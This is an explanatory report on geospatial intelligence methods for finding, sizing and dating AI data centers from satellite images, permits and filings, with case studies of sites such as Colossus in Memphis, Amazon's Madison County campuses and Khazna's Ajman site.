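# Geospatial intelligence methods for tracking the physical location of advanced AI compute

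## What is being tracked, and with what images and records

Geospatial intelligence is the practice of inferring activity at a place from images and other data tied to it. For decades, mostly governments did this. According to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*, the United States government has operated spy satellites since the late 1950s, and private companies got permission to fly their own only in 1992. Today anyone can order a satellite picture sharp enough to count the fans on a roof. In the past few years, researchers, commercial analysts, journalists and residents have used these pictures, permits and utility filings to follow the construction of AI data centers.

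An AI data center is a building or group of nearby buildings, under one operator or hardware owner, that runs chips specialized for AI. Companies use these sites to train models and then run them for customers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that maintains an open database of the largest sites, generally groups buildings less than 10 km apart, though it sets no hard limit on distance. One "data center" in the database may therefore be a single hall or a campus spread over several plots.

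Analysts try to establish where a site is, how large it is, whether it is running, who uses it, and which models its users trained there. Each answer is less certain than the one before. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is among the best documented sites in the world, and anyone can find it on a map. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated the power available to its computers at 946 megawatts (MW), based on cooling equipment, drone images and company disclosures. To judge when the first chips there had started work, Epoch AI relied on gas turbines that looked connected in an October 2025 image, posts by Elon Musk, and a later financial filing. The list of users (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor) comes from news of business deals, because overhead images cannot show who uses the computers. Epoch AI does not say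 how the capacity is split among the three or name any model that they trained there.

### What the buildings contain

The basic unit inside an AI data center is the rack, a cabinet a little over 2 m tall that takes up about half a square meter of floor. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI, and draws more than 100 kilowatts (kW), enough for about 100 American homes. Racks in non-AI data centers commonly draw 10 kW. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives these figures and describes how the heat is removed. Air cannot carry it away fast enough, so operators pump a liquid coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the computer rooms to outdoor equipment that releases it into the atmosphere. That equipment is usually either a cooling tower, which has large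 fans and evaporates water, or an air-cooled chiller, a box-shaped unit with many small fans.

This last step makes a large site hard to conceal. The chips can sit behind blank walls, but their heat has to reach the open air, and at this density the cooling equipment has to go outdoors or on the roof. The power supply is also conspicuous, because a large site needs a substation to step down high-voltage grid power and normally has rows of backup diesel generators. The OpenAI and Oracle site at Abilene, Texas, known as Stargate, occupies 875 acres, and about 3,000 people were working on it in July 2025. Its developer planned for 1.2 gigawatts (GW), a little more than the average demand of Seattle.

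Data centers that are hard to conceal can still be hard to find. A smaller one may sit inside an ordinary commercial building, and Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, although one building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* expresses doubt that analysts can reliably identify even very large sites from images alone unless they already have some idea where to look.

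### Units of power and computing

Reports about data centers often give a figure in megawatts without saying whether it refers to IT power or facility power. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment alone. Facility power is IT power plus the power for cooling, electrical losses and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Companies usually publish an average PUE instead, calculated from energy used over a period, which tends to be slightly lower because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Where it has no better evidence, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

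Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents because chips differ in speed. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, whose peak speed is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI chose 8-bit speed because, to its knowledge, most of the largest training runs use numbers of that size.

The first group of chips at Colossus 2 shows how the units relate. SpaceX, the parent company, reported about 110,000 GB200 processors and about 210 MW of "compute power" in its IPO filing. Epoch AI assumes the 210 MW covers only the AI servers and adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the facility power would be about 335 MW. Each processor equals roughly 2.5 H100s, so the group totals 278,000 H100-equivalents.

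Nvidia uses "GB200" for a module with two GPUs, but people in the industry often use the name for a single GPU. Epoch AI's total assumes the second meaning, and the power figure supports this. Spread over 110,000 GPUs, 210 MW is 1.9 kW each, or about 137 kW for a rack of 72, in line with the known draw of such racks. If SpaceX had meant modules, the same rack would draw under 70 kW, which is too little.

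Sites rank differently by power than by computing capacity. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has more IT power than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Epoch AI's list (1,037 MW against 946 MW) but fewer H100-equivalents (818,000 against 1,112,000), because the two sites use different chips. Both units measure capacity, not use. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

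### Images: sharpness, price and delay

The resolution of an image is the length on the ground that one pixel covers. Analysts use both 10 m images and finer 30 cm ones. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose images are free, record visible light at 10 m. At that resolution a 200 m hall is 20 pixels long and cleared land stands out well, but cooling equipment does not stand out because it is too small. The fans on one of Google's cooling towers in Omaha, Nebraska, are 5.5 m across, which is about half a pixel at 10 m and 18 pixels at 30 cm. The Federation of American Scientists recommends 50 cm or finer for identifying the main features of a site, and Epoch AI wants 30 cm or finer for counting fans.

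Google Earth is a free archive with many sharp images, but analysts can't choose the dates. The Federation of American Scientists used six images from the archive for one site in the United Arab Emirates, with gaps of 13 to 197 days between them. A Sentinel-2 image from October 2024, during the longest gap, showed that the ground had already been disturbed.

Buyers can get sharp images by choosing existing ones from a company's archive or by "tasking" a satellite, which means asking its operator to take a new image of the site. SkyWatch's *Pricing* lists the rates of the marketplace that Epoch AI mostly uses, and SkyFi's *Pricing* (2025) lists the rates of another.

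| Image | Resolution | Price per km² | Smallest order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | free | none |
| Google Earth | varies | free | none |
| SkyWatch, archive | 30–49 cm | from $19 | 1 km² |
| SkyWatch, new | 30–49 cm | from $29 | 1 km² |
| SkyFi, archive | 31–50 cm | $8 | 5 km² |
| SkyFi, new | 31–50 cm | $12 | 25 km² |
| SkyFi, new | 16–30 cm | $30 | 25 km² |

The price of an image depends as much on the minimum order as on the rate per square kilometer. A new image of the whole Abilene site, which covers 3.5 km², starts at about $100 from SkyWatch. SkyFi charges a lower rate for the same sharpness, but its 25 km² minimum order brings the price to $300, and its sharpest new satellite images cost at least $750. The Federation of American Scientists gives a range of hundreds to several thousand dollars per image and says recent sharp imagery is often prohibitively expensive. At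 current list prices, that description is too pessimistic for a single image of one site, but it is fairer for monitoring many sites. One $750 image a month of each of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $860,000 a year.

How often a satellite provides a usable image depends on its orbit and the weather. Under clear skies, two Sentinel-2 satellites can image a site every 5 days at the equator and every 2–3 days at middle latitudes, according to the *Sentinel-2 Mission Guide* from the European Space Agency (ESA). ESA is keeping an older third satellite in service until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sentinel-2A Extension Campaign*. With all three, the normal interval is about 3 days, according to CESBIO's *Three Sentinel-2 satellites instead of two*. Clouds make these intervals much longer. For Europe and Africa, the mission's designers aimed for a cloud-free product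 only every 15 to 30 days, according to eoPortal's *Copernicus Sentinel-2*. Anyone dating an event from Sentinel-2 images should therefore expect an uncertainty of weeks in a cloudy season.

Commercial satellites pass more often. Planet Labs photographs much of the Earth daily with about 200 satellites, and Vantor can return to a high-priority site 15 times a day. Most data centers are not high-priority sites, though, and a sharp image of one generally exists only if somebody requested it. When Epoch AI updated its Colossus 2 entry on August 12, 2026, its latest sharp image was seven weeks old. Archived images arrive quickly (SkyFi delivers them within 24 hours, according to the investigative journalism group Bellingcat), but before paying, buyers see only a blurred preview that shows cloud cover and little else. Vendors can also hold images back. During the 2026 war with Iran, Planet announced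 a 14-day delay on images of some parts of the Middle East, a region where companies are building large AI sites.

### Records on paper

Images show what stands on a site on a given day, but they are poor evidence of what the owner plans to build next and don't show who leases the site. Analysts look for this information in permits and other records. In the United States, a developer normally needs an air permit (official permission to run equipment that pollutes the air) for its backup generators, and the application may include the number of buildings, the blueprints and the facility's owner. Land records, tax agreements, utility announcements and company filings, such as SpaceX's, provide more details. Local governments differ in how much they put online, and plans change after approval, so Epoch AI checks permits and images against each other wherever it has both.

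### Who tracks the sites, and why

Official statistics on data centers are sparse despite the scale of investment. In *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, Yglesias (2026) describes abandoning an article because he could find no apparent answer to how many data centers the United States built in 2025. Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) puts the planned capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle at more than $750 billion for 2026, up 67% in a year.

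Epoch AI opened its database of frontier data centers in November 2025 with 13 American sites. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) lists the public, researchers, policymakers and investors as its intended readers. The database has since grown to 96 sites with a total of 15.1 GW of IT power, but it probably still omits more than half of the world's AI computing capacity. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain said the motive was that insiders have proprietary data that most people arguing about the future of AI lack. Epoch AI also publishes its formulas and some of its mistakes so that outsiders can check the work.

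The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, published a much narrower study that follows construction at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and identifies equipment at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. A trained imagery analyst wrote it, partly in response to Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who had argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The analyst concedes that nobody can see a chip from orbit and argues for a more modest use of the images, checking visible construction against what companies announce. The analyst had also worked on Epoch AI's image annotations, so where the study and Epoch AI agree about Colossus, each is only weak confirmation of the other.

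Governments are the main audience for this work. They want to plan electricity supply and compare themselves with rivals. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), for example, used satellite images to compare a leading Chinese site with Colossus 2. If states ever agree to limit AI development, they will also need a way to verify compliance, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team that analyzes satellite images for nuclear safeguards.

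Residents have more immediate concerns, mainly noise, water, electricity and exhaust. *Who's Building That Data Center?* (Bartz, 2026) describes Powered By Who, a map of proposed, contested and operating sites across the United States. In Memphis, opponents of the first Colossus site used aerial photographs from a single flight in spring 2025 to show that it had 35 gas turbines. xAI had permits for 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

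SemiAnalysis sells investors and suppliers a more detailed dataset, the *Datacenter Industry Model*, which tracks more than 5,000 facilities through property records, permits, satellite images and freedom-of-information requests. Its customers also include cloud companies watching their competitors, while chip and equipment makers use it to learn which sites will be late. SemiAnalysis advertises a building-by-building breakdown of OpenAI's and Anthropic's megawatts into training and everyday use. That would largely answer the last of the analyst's five questions, but only subscribers can see the model, so outsiders cannot test it.

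Trackers sometimes disagree, even about construction. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* relays a Financial Times report, based on SynMax satellite data, of likely delays that the companies deny. Another firm, Sightline Climate, estimated that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW due to open in the United States in 2026 was under construction. SemiAnalysis replied that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than that for themselves, and that Sightline probably follows only large, publicly announced projects. SemiAnalysis sells a competing product, so it has an interest in making this objection, but the objection is reasonable because the share of projects found to be delayed depends heavily on which projects a firm knows about.

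## Recognizing an AI data center in a single satellite image

In a satellite image, an AI data center looks like a large flat-roofed building with machinery around it. Warehouses and factories can have the same outline, so analysts pay more attention to the machinery. The Federation of American Scientists and Epoch AI look for much the same equipment, but most of it resembles equipment found at ordinary commercial and industrial sites.

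| Sign | Shape from above | Resolution needed | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hall | Largest building on the site, with a flat or gently sloping roof, often white | 10 m for the building, 50 cm for its surroundings | Warehouses, factories |
| Cooling tower | Rectangular block with a few large round fans, in a row or cluster | 50 cm | Air-cooled condensers, towers at other large buildings |
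| Air-cooled chiller | Box with a grid of small fans, in rows | 30 cm or finer | Backup generators, chillers at hospitals and hotels |
| Backup generator | Thin rectangle without fans, in an evenly spaced row beside the hall | 50 cm | Chillers, shipping containers |
| Gas turbine | Larger unit with a round exhaust stack | 50 cm | Backup generators, turbines serving someone else |
| Substation | Flat gray lot with thin steel frames, boxes and cables | 50 cm | Switchyards, a neighbor's substation |

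### The signs one by one

The main hall's roof is pale to reflect sunlight and flat so that cooling equipment is easier to install. Size is a weak clue because many warehouses fall in the same range as data centers. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 18,000 m² per site in Virginia and 51,000 m² in Nebraska.

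Cooling towers are the easiest equipment to spot because of their large fans, and they are stronger evidence beside a small building than a large one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a US government survey of commercial buildings, in which 43% of those larger than 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones. A hall for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 m², so a bank of towers beside a building that small would be very unusual. The argument is sound, but it doesn't apply to the biggest sites, because towers are common on buildings the size of a typical hyperscale hall. For those buildings, analysts have to consider how many towers there are. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven, with two fans each.

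Identifying air-cooled chillers requires sharper images. Epoch AI counted 24 fans on each chiller at the Abilene site, but in a coarser image chillers and generators both look like plain boxes. Koopmanschap and Barten note that hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices also use chillers, and that central chillers serve 19% of American commercial floor space. A data center of about 1 MW may have no outdoor equipment that a hospital lacks. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, where satellites can't photograph them.

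Individual backup generators are hard to identify because they look like plain, pale containers, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. Their arrangement is a better clue, since operators line up many of them at regular intervals along the wall of the hall.

Gas turbines are larger and have cylindrical stacks that appear as circles from above. Many sites have none because their power comes from plants elsewhere. Installing turbines changes the look of the whole site. Evan Simon, a reporter at the news organization Floodlight, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that data centers increasingly look like power plants rather than the windowless warehouses people picture.

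A substation is easy to confuse with a switchyard, which routes power without changing its voltage. Only the substation has transformers, and these are hard to identify. For *Comparing Object Detection Models for Electrical Substation Component Mapping*, Bansal, Mody and colleagues (2025) trained 16 computer-vision models on 1,389 images of American substations. Transformers were among the hardest parts for the models to detect, because they are small and vary in appearance. Even a correctly identified substation next to a data center may supply an unrelated factory, and the cables that would show which site it supplies may run underground.

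### Ruling out warehouses and factories

According to the Federation of American Scientists, a building as large as a data hall but with only trucks or loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. This test works on finished buildings, but a new data hall can be mistaken for a warehouse because the roof goes on before the cooling equipment arrives. Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* describes a Mississippi site where four buildings looked complete while a fifth had a roof but no cooling.

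Companies also turn warehouses into data centers. xAI's Colossus 2 began as a million-square-foot warehouse (about 93,000 m²), so a judgment based on the building's shape would have been wrong either before or after the conversion.

Factories are harder to exclude, because many have their own substations and cooling. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, reasoning that warehouses and factories seldom have all three. This combination is good evidence of a data center, but a site that lacks part of it may still be one. Colossus 2, now among the largest in the world, would have failed this test in August 2025. In an image from that month, SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers, enough for roughly 200 MW, but found neither a substation nor turbines. xAI had installed turbines across the state line in Mississippi.

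Even a full set of signs shows only that a building is probably a data center. It may run ordinary cloud services and contain few AI chips. Guidi and colleagues could not separate such facilities from AI data centers in their data. Cryptocurrency mines can also be mistaken for AI data centers, since they too draw a great deal of power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a federal count of 137 mines in the United States, the largest around 500 MW.

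The amount of cooling relative to floor area is a useful clue because it reflects how much power a building uses per square meter. The sites that Guidi and colleagues studied average about 1,600 watts of power capacity per square meter of building. Koopmanschap and Barten's example of a 10 MW AI hall of 2,000 m² would have 5,000, about three times as much. Unusually dense cooling therefore suggests an AI data center but doesn't prove it. Epoch AI also filters by age and, with some exceptions, includes only sites that start operating in 2024 or later.

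### The signs together at Colossus

xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus, has nearly every sign in one place. The Federation of American Scientists study labels them on an Airbus image from October 19, 2025. The main building stands in the middle, with a flat white roof and a footprint much larger than anything near it. The analyst accepts that the hall might not be recognizable by itself and relies on its size and the equipment around it.

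Three gray rectangular lots are substations. Their thin steel frames can cast stark shadows, which make them easier to see. The analyst could check two of the three against a satellite image that the Memphis utility had annotated in July 2024 to show one existing substation and the plot for another.

The image also shows 12 gas turbines in neat rows, all facing the same way. The number was by then within the limit of xAI's permit. Each turbine has a cylindrical exhaust stack, a square gray air filter north of the stack, and a mushroom-shaped cap beyond the filter. The backup generators are smaller, pale boxes, also in rows. Southwest of the hall, an unpaved lot holds white objects that the analyst takes to be mobile containers, probably for storage or construction. They are similar in shape to the generators, so their position helps distinguish them.

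A single image can show that equipment is present, but often not that it is working. The October image shows both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, a combination the analyst calls unique to Colossus, but later images suggest that the site was partway through replacing the chillers with towers. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, xAI had begun removing chillers and adding large towers by mid-September 2025, and had disconnected or removed every chiller by February 2026. The third substation was also unfinished when the October image was taken. Epoch AI saw construction in its yard on that date and found cables connecting it to the building only in the February image.

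The Colossus exercise was also easy, because the analyst knew in advance what the building was. It is good evidence that a trained person can label the parts of a known site, but it did not test whether someone could pick the same building out of the rest of industrial Memphis.

### How designs vary

The Federation of American Scientists drew most of its descriptions from American sites run by leading AI developers, and it presents them as guidelines. Designs differ considerably between companies. Google's Omaha buildings have prominent cooling towers, unlike Amazon's standard building. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin uses air-cooled condensers, fan units that Epoch AI at first mistook for cooling towers. The resulting capacity estimate of 1.5 GW was far too high for a building of that size, which signaled an error, but a smaller error of the same kind might have gone unnoticed.

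Designs also vary within a company. Colossus 1 now relies on cooling towers, but Epoch AI lists air-cooled condensers and chillers at Colossus 2, in the same city. Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, combines weatherproof tents, rented colocation buildings and Meta's traditional halls, according to Epoch AI notes quoted by 404 Media. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* reports that Meta demolished a building still under construction because its old design could not supply enough power for the floor area, and replaced it with an AI-ready one. A search for Meta's older type of hall would have missed the replacement.

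The clearest difference between countries is in the substations. They are usually in open lots in the United States, but in China they are often inside a rectangular building, with only the cables visible. In the United Arab Emirates, operators may put them indoors to protect them from the heat. An analyst trained on American images could easily mistake such a building for an office or a storeroom.

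### The search of Madison County

Data centers are much easier to find when a company reuses one design. Epoch AI relied on this when searching for Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Its researchers had learned from The New York Times that Amazon had data centers in the state, and later read that some were in this county, but they had no address.

The researchers scanned a large part of the county by eye in Google Earth and noticed a big patch of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they found buildings that could be data centers and compared them with a sharp aerial image of an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. The buildings matched, so they concluded that they had found another Amazon data center.

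The news report narrowed the search area from a country to a county and named the owner. The researchers used the cleared land to decide where to zoom in, and the Indiana comparison ruled out a warehouse or factory under construction. The comparison was especially useful because Amazon's cooling is hard to see. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site*, which covers a site at Canton in the same county, still lists the cooling type as unknown, even though an October 2025 image confirmed that five buildings had their cooling and generators in place.

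Timing helped too. Clearing at Canton began in October 2023, and bare earth is easy to spot until the owner finishes and landscapes the site. The method also works better on familiar designs. If Amazon had used a new type of building in Mississippi, the researchers would have had cleared land and a plausible rumor, but no known design to match.

The match could not identify the user. Epoch AI names Anthropic as the possible user of the Canton site and marks this as speculative.

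### Starting from an address

Guidi and colleagues instead began with a list of 675 American hyperscale data centers from Baxtel, a company that sells information about the industry, and used images to check it. The list gave each site's provider, address and coordinates.

The researchers first converted each address into a point on the map. Common geocoding software may place the point on the street, so they used a method that puts it on the roof of the building or, failing that, in the center of the land parcel. They then took the outlines of more than 64 million American buildings from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, and selected the outline that contained each point, which gave them the building's area. Finally, they examined aerial and satellite images of each location for large, uniform buildings, several similar structures side by side, and visible electrical equipment.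 They kept a site when the point, outline and image were all consistent with a hyperscale data center.

Filtering left 403 of the 675 sites, or 60%. A site could drop out for reasons unrelated to whether it existed. Some addresses had no rooftop point, and others belonged to a different building on the same campus. Some images were out of date, and some data centers were too new to appear on the map.

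The sites that dropped out were the ones with the thinnest records. Baxtel had power figures for 397 of the original 675 sites and for 397 of the final 403. This matters less for the study, which aimed to estimate electricity use and emissions, than for a search for AI compute, where the newest buildings are often the most important.

The method is good at correcting a list. It can move a point from the roadside to the right roof, or replace an unsupported entry with a building that someone has looked at, but it cannot add a site missing from Baxtel's list. The final check is also lenient. The researchers asked whether a building could reasonably be a hyperscale data center, so a large warehouse next to a substation might pass if its address were already on the list.

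### Searching without a lead

Analysts disagree about whether images can reveal a data center that nobody has reported. The Federation of American Scientists doubts it because recent, sharp images are hard to obtain, a finished site changes little from month to month, and the buildings may be too generic to recognize. However, Epoch AI's researchers came across new Amazon and Microsoft data centers while searching the New Albany Business Park for part of Meta's Prometheus.

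That discovery is evidence that a person can recognize an unreported site from its appearance. But the site was in a business park where Meta was already building, and companies tend to cluster where there is land and power. The Madison County search covered a wider area, but the researchers knew that Amazon was there. In both cases they had some idea of where to look. When a search of published images fails, Epoch AI uses AI tools to look for permits and other documents that often contain a more exact address.

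The task quickly gets harder as the search area grows. OpenStreetMap has about 95,000 American building outlines for every site on Baxtel's list. If an analyst wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a national search would produce about 64,000 false leads. Most of the outlines are houses, which a minimum size would exclude, but the warehouses and factories most often mistaken for data centers would remain.

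Cost is another obstacle. At SkyFi's rate of $12 per km², new images of all of Madison County (about 1,900 km²) would cost around $23,000, and new images of the contiguous United States would cost nearly $100 million. Free archives would avoid this expense where their images are recent enough.

The Federation of American Scientists is probably right that searching a whole country by eye is impractical, but Epoch AI has shown that searching a county or a business park is manageable. An analyst who knows only the county can find a site if it is large and either still under construction or similar to one the analyst already knows. Software that examines every building might make a nationwide search practical if its rate of false alarms were low enough.

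## Dating construction and start-up from repeated images

Comparing satellite images of a site from different days shows roughly when it changed. If a hall has no roof on March 1 and has one on April 10, the builders put it on sometime in those 40 days. Most construction dates from images are ranges like this, even where a database gives a single day. Epoch AI warns that its dates may lag behind the real events. Repeated images are better for tracking construction than operation, because a finished site changes little.

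### Stages of construction

The Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages that an analyst can follow. The last is commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before the site goes into service.

| Stage | What is visible from above | Resolution needed to date it |
|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Bare earth with a sharp boundary | 10 m |
| Data hall planning | Outlines of the halls on the ground | 10 m for the outline, 50 cm for detail |
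| Foundation work | Dark or pale slabs inside the outline | 10 m for the start, 50 cm for progress |
| Steel framing | Thin metal supports above the slab | 50 cm |
| Roofing | One large, even surface | 10 m |
| Cladding | Outer walls, mostly hidden from overhead | 50 cm or finer, if at all |
| Cooling and substations | Rows of machinery beside or on the hall | 50 cm, or 30 cm to count fans |
| Commissioning | Turning fans, less construction equipment | 30 cm, or video from a drone |

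Epoch AI uses Sentinel-2 to date land clearing, the start of new buildings and the completion of roofs. Neither organization gives a separate figure for framing or cladding, but a steel beam is far narrower than one of Sentinel-2's 10 m pixels.

Clearing is the easiest stage to date. To measure the area of several campuses, Epoch AI traced the edge of the bare ground in Sentinel-2 images and compared images from different dates to confirm which land the builders had cleared just before construction. Foundations are visible for a shorter time, but the Federation of American Scientists suggests that they may show how many rows of racks the hall will hold, a detail the roof later hides. Archived images from those few months can therefore be worth buying years later.

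The stages overlap, and each building on a campus has its own schedule, so a single start date for the whole campus would be misleading. One image in Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* shows three buildings that look complete, a fourth with 17 cooling units on the roof but an unfinished shell, and the outline of a fifth at foundation level.

### Change detection step by step

To track construction at one site, an analyst can compare two images. The Center for Progressive Reform's webinar for community groups, *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), demonstrated a free script for getting them. The user enters the coordinates, the size of the area and two periods, and the script downloads a Sentinel-2 image for each period within about five minutes. The user can then stretch a developer's site plan over the image, using roads, property lines and the plan's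 scale as guides, to see which planned buildings have appeared.

Comparing dozens of sites over many years requires a measurement. Janosov (2026), in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, describes a typical procedure:

1. Align the images. Software places them all on the same 10 m grid, so that a given pixel covers the same ground every year. Otherwise a small shift would look like change along every road and roof edge.
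2. Mask the clouds. The Sentinel-2 data include a label for each pixel, and the software discards those labeled as cloud or shadow. These labels are only about 84% accurate, so Janosov also combines many images and takes the median value of each pixel, which removes most of the remaining cloud.
3. Match the seasons. A field in July and the same field in January differ as much as a field and a building site. Janosov finds the month when each area is greenest and builds one combined image per year around that month.
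4. Calculate an index that reduces the colors of each pixel to one number.
5. Subtract the surroundings. A drought makes the whole district less green, so Janosov subtracts the average for the land more than 3 km away from the value for the site.
6. Find the break. This is the first year in which the site's value falls more than three standard deviations below its average for 2017–2019.
7. Check the result by eye.

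The index in step 4 is the normalized difference vegetation index, or NDVI:

NDVI = (NIR − Red) / (NIR + Red)

NIR and Red are the shares of near-infrared and red light that the ground reflects. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared, so dense vegetation has an NDVI of up to about 0.9. Bare soil and concrete reflect similar amounts of both, so their values are near zero.

Suppose a field reflects 40% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light. Its NDVI is (0.40 − 0.05) / (0.40 + 0.05) = 0.78. A year later, builders have cleared the field, and the bare soil reflects 25% of near-infrared light and 20% of red light. Its NDVI is now (0.25 − 0.20) / (0.25 + 0.20) = 0.11, a drop of 0.67. But the year was also dry, and the NDVI of the surrounding farmland fell from 0.75 to 0.65. The field therefore went from 0.03 above its surroundings to 0.54 below them, a relative drop of 0.57,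 and the other 0.10 was due to the weather.

Suppose the field's relative values in the three baseline years were +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04. Their average is 0.02 and their standard deviation about 0.03, so the threshold is roughly −0.06. The value of −0.54 is far below that, so it counts as a break. However, three years are very few for estimating normal variation, and if the three values were almost identical, one bad harvest could cross the threshold. Janosov calls the rule a first-pass detector, not a formal statistical test, which is why the last step matters.

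### Results for 42 American sites

Janosov applied the method to the largest data centers, by estimated electricity use, in a Business Insider database of about a thousand American facilities. Merging duplicate entries left 42 campuses. Janosov traced their boundaries by hand because automatic searches of OpenStreetMap often returned a neighbor's building.

Nineteen of the 42 sites showed a construction break between 2020 and 2025, most often in 2023. At 14 of these, the NDVI fell by at least 0.15 relative to the surroundings, with a median fall of 0.35 and a maximum of 0.54. The clearest example is Meta's Hyperion site, on former farmland in Louisiana. Its NDVI stayed within about 0.15 of its surroundings until 2023, but was 0.43 below them in 2025 and 0.53 below in 2026. The change faded out within about 250 m of the site's edge, so a drought could not have caused it.

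The other 23 sites showed no break, either because they were older than the 2017 images or because their owners built on land that was already bare or developed. Developed land was the main land cover at 17 of the 42 sites in 2018. This is a serious gap for tracking AI compute, because a company that converts a warehouse, as xAI did for Colossus 2, may clear no vegetation.

The method also dates clearing only to the year, because it uses one combined image per year. Land cleared after the greenest month will not show a drop until the next year. Construction at Hyperion began in 2024, but the large drop appears in the 2025 value. An analyst who needs a more precise date can use the result to choose which individual images to check.

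Janosov had no independent construction dates for the sites, so the accuracy of the 19 break years is unknown. The study also started from known data centers. A drop in NDVI shows that vegetation disappeared, but a new warehouse or housing estate would cause the same drop. The procedure is therefore good for dating a known site but poorly suited to finding new ones.

### The Ajman data center

NDVI is of little use in a desert, where there is hardly any vegetation to clear. For the Ajman site in the United Arab Emirates, the Federation of American Scientists compared images by eye and checked them against announcements from the developer, Khazna Data Centers.

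Khazna announced the project on October 15, 2024, with plans for 20 halls of 5 MW each on 100,000 m², and said it had already broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this claim, showing the outline of the site and a dark line across disturbed ground. A sharper image from November 16 shows that the line was the beginning of a paved road. Preparations may have started much earlier, since an image from May 3, 2024 shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, but an analyst could not have known from that image alone that a data center was planned.

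On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, with bare ground still exposed to the east. Fast work in those 18 days does not convincingly explain the difference, because images from May 28 and June 10 show pale slabs, likely concrete, still covering a dark base layer that was probably asphalt or a waterproof membrane. The thin metal supports standing on the base were nearing completion only around August 22, and the eastern end of the hall still had none.

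If those supports are the "steel structures", the announcement was about four months early. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that Khazna may have meant something else, perhaps parts not yet visible at the site. Khazna may also have meant only the first part of the building, since the same update mentions an "initial project phase". The images show that the frame of the whole hall was unfinished in April 2025, but they can't show what Khazna meant. The suggestion that it timed the news to look ahead of schedule is a guess about motive.

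The evidence about the opening date is stronger because it doesn't depend on a definition. In October 2024 Khazna said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months. The hall's frame was still unfinished in late August, so the site could not meet the first date, and builders were still working on the roof on November 13. By April 2025 Khazna itself had moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

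The Federation of American Scientists calls the original 15-month schedule aggressive because most data centers take 18 to 30 months. That range runs from concept to commissioning, but Khazna was counting from after it had broken ground, so the comparison makes the schedule look somewhat more extreme than it was.

### Signs that a building is running

A building can look finished for months before its computers start running, so analysts look for signs that the cooling system is operating. The most useful sign in satellite images is a side effect of how the cameras work.

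Most satellites that take very sharp images build up each image with rows of detectors that sweep over the ground as the satellite moves, with different rows for different colors. The rows are a few millimeters or centimeters apart, so each passes over the same spot at a slightly different moment. In *Exploiting Satellite Focal Plane Geometry for Automatic Extraction of Traffic Flow*, Krauß (2014) puts the delay at about 0.16 seconds between the color rows and the black-and-white row on the Pléiades satellites, and about 0.3 seconds between two groups of color rows on WorldView-2.

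Software then lines up the layers by the ground and combines them. A moving object is in a different place in each layer, so its colors separate. *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (2024) shows an image of San Diego in which an airplane appears as three colored copies. The boats move too slowly for their colors to separate completely, so they have a green front edge and a blue rear edge.

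If a cooling fan turns twice a second, its blades rotate by about 115 degrees in 0.16 seconds. The image's color layers then record the blades in different positions, and flecks of color appear over the fan. The effect depends on the satellite. On WorldView-2, the blue, green and red rows all pass within 0.016 seconds, when the same blades would turn by only 12 degrees. A picture from those three rows alone would therefore show much less color.

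Colored fans are good evidence that the fans were turning, but gray fans are only weak evidence that they were not. Krauß tested software that searched for the same color separation in vehicles around Munich. The software found only 51% of the 4,020 moving vehicles that students had marked by hand, and mostly missed those with little contrast against the road. Of its 3,615 detections, 43% did not match a marked vehicle, although some of these were real vehicles the students had missed. Fans are easier to detect in one respect, because the analyst already knows where they are.

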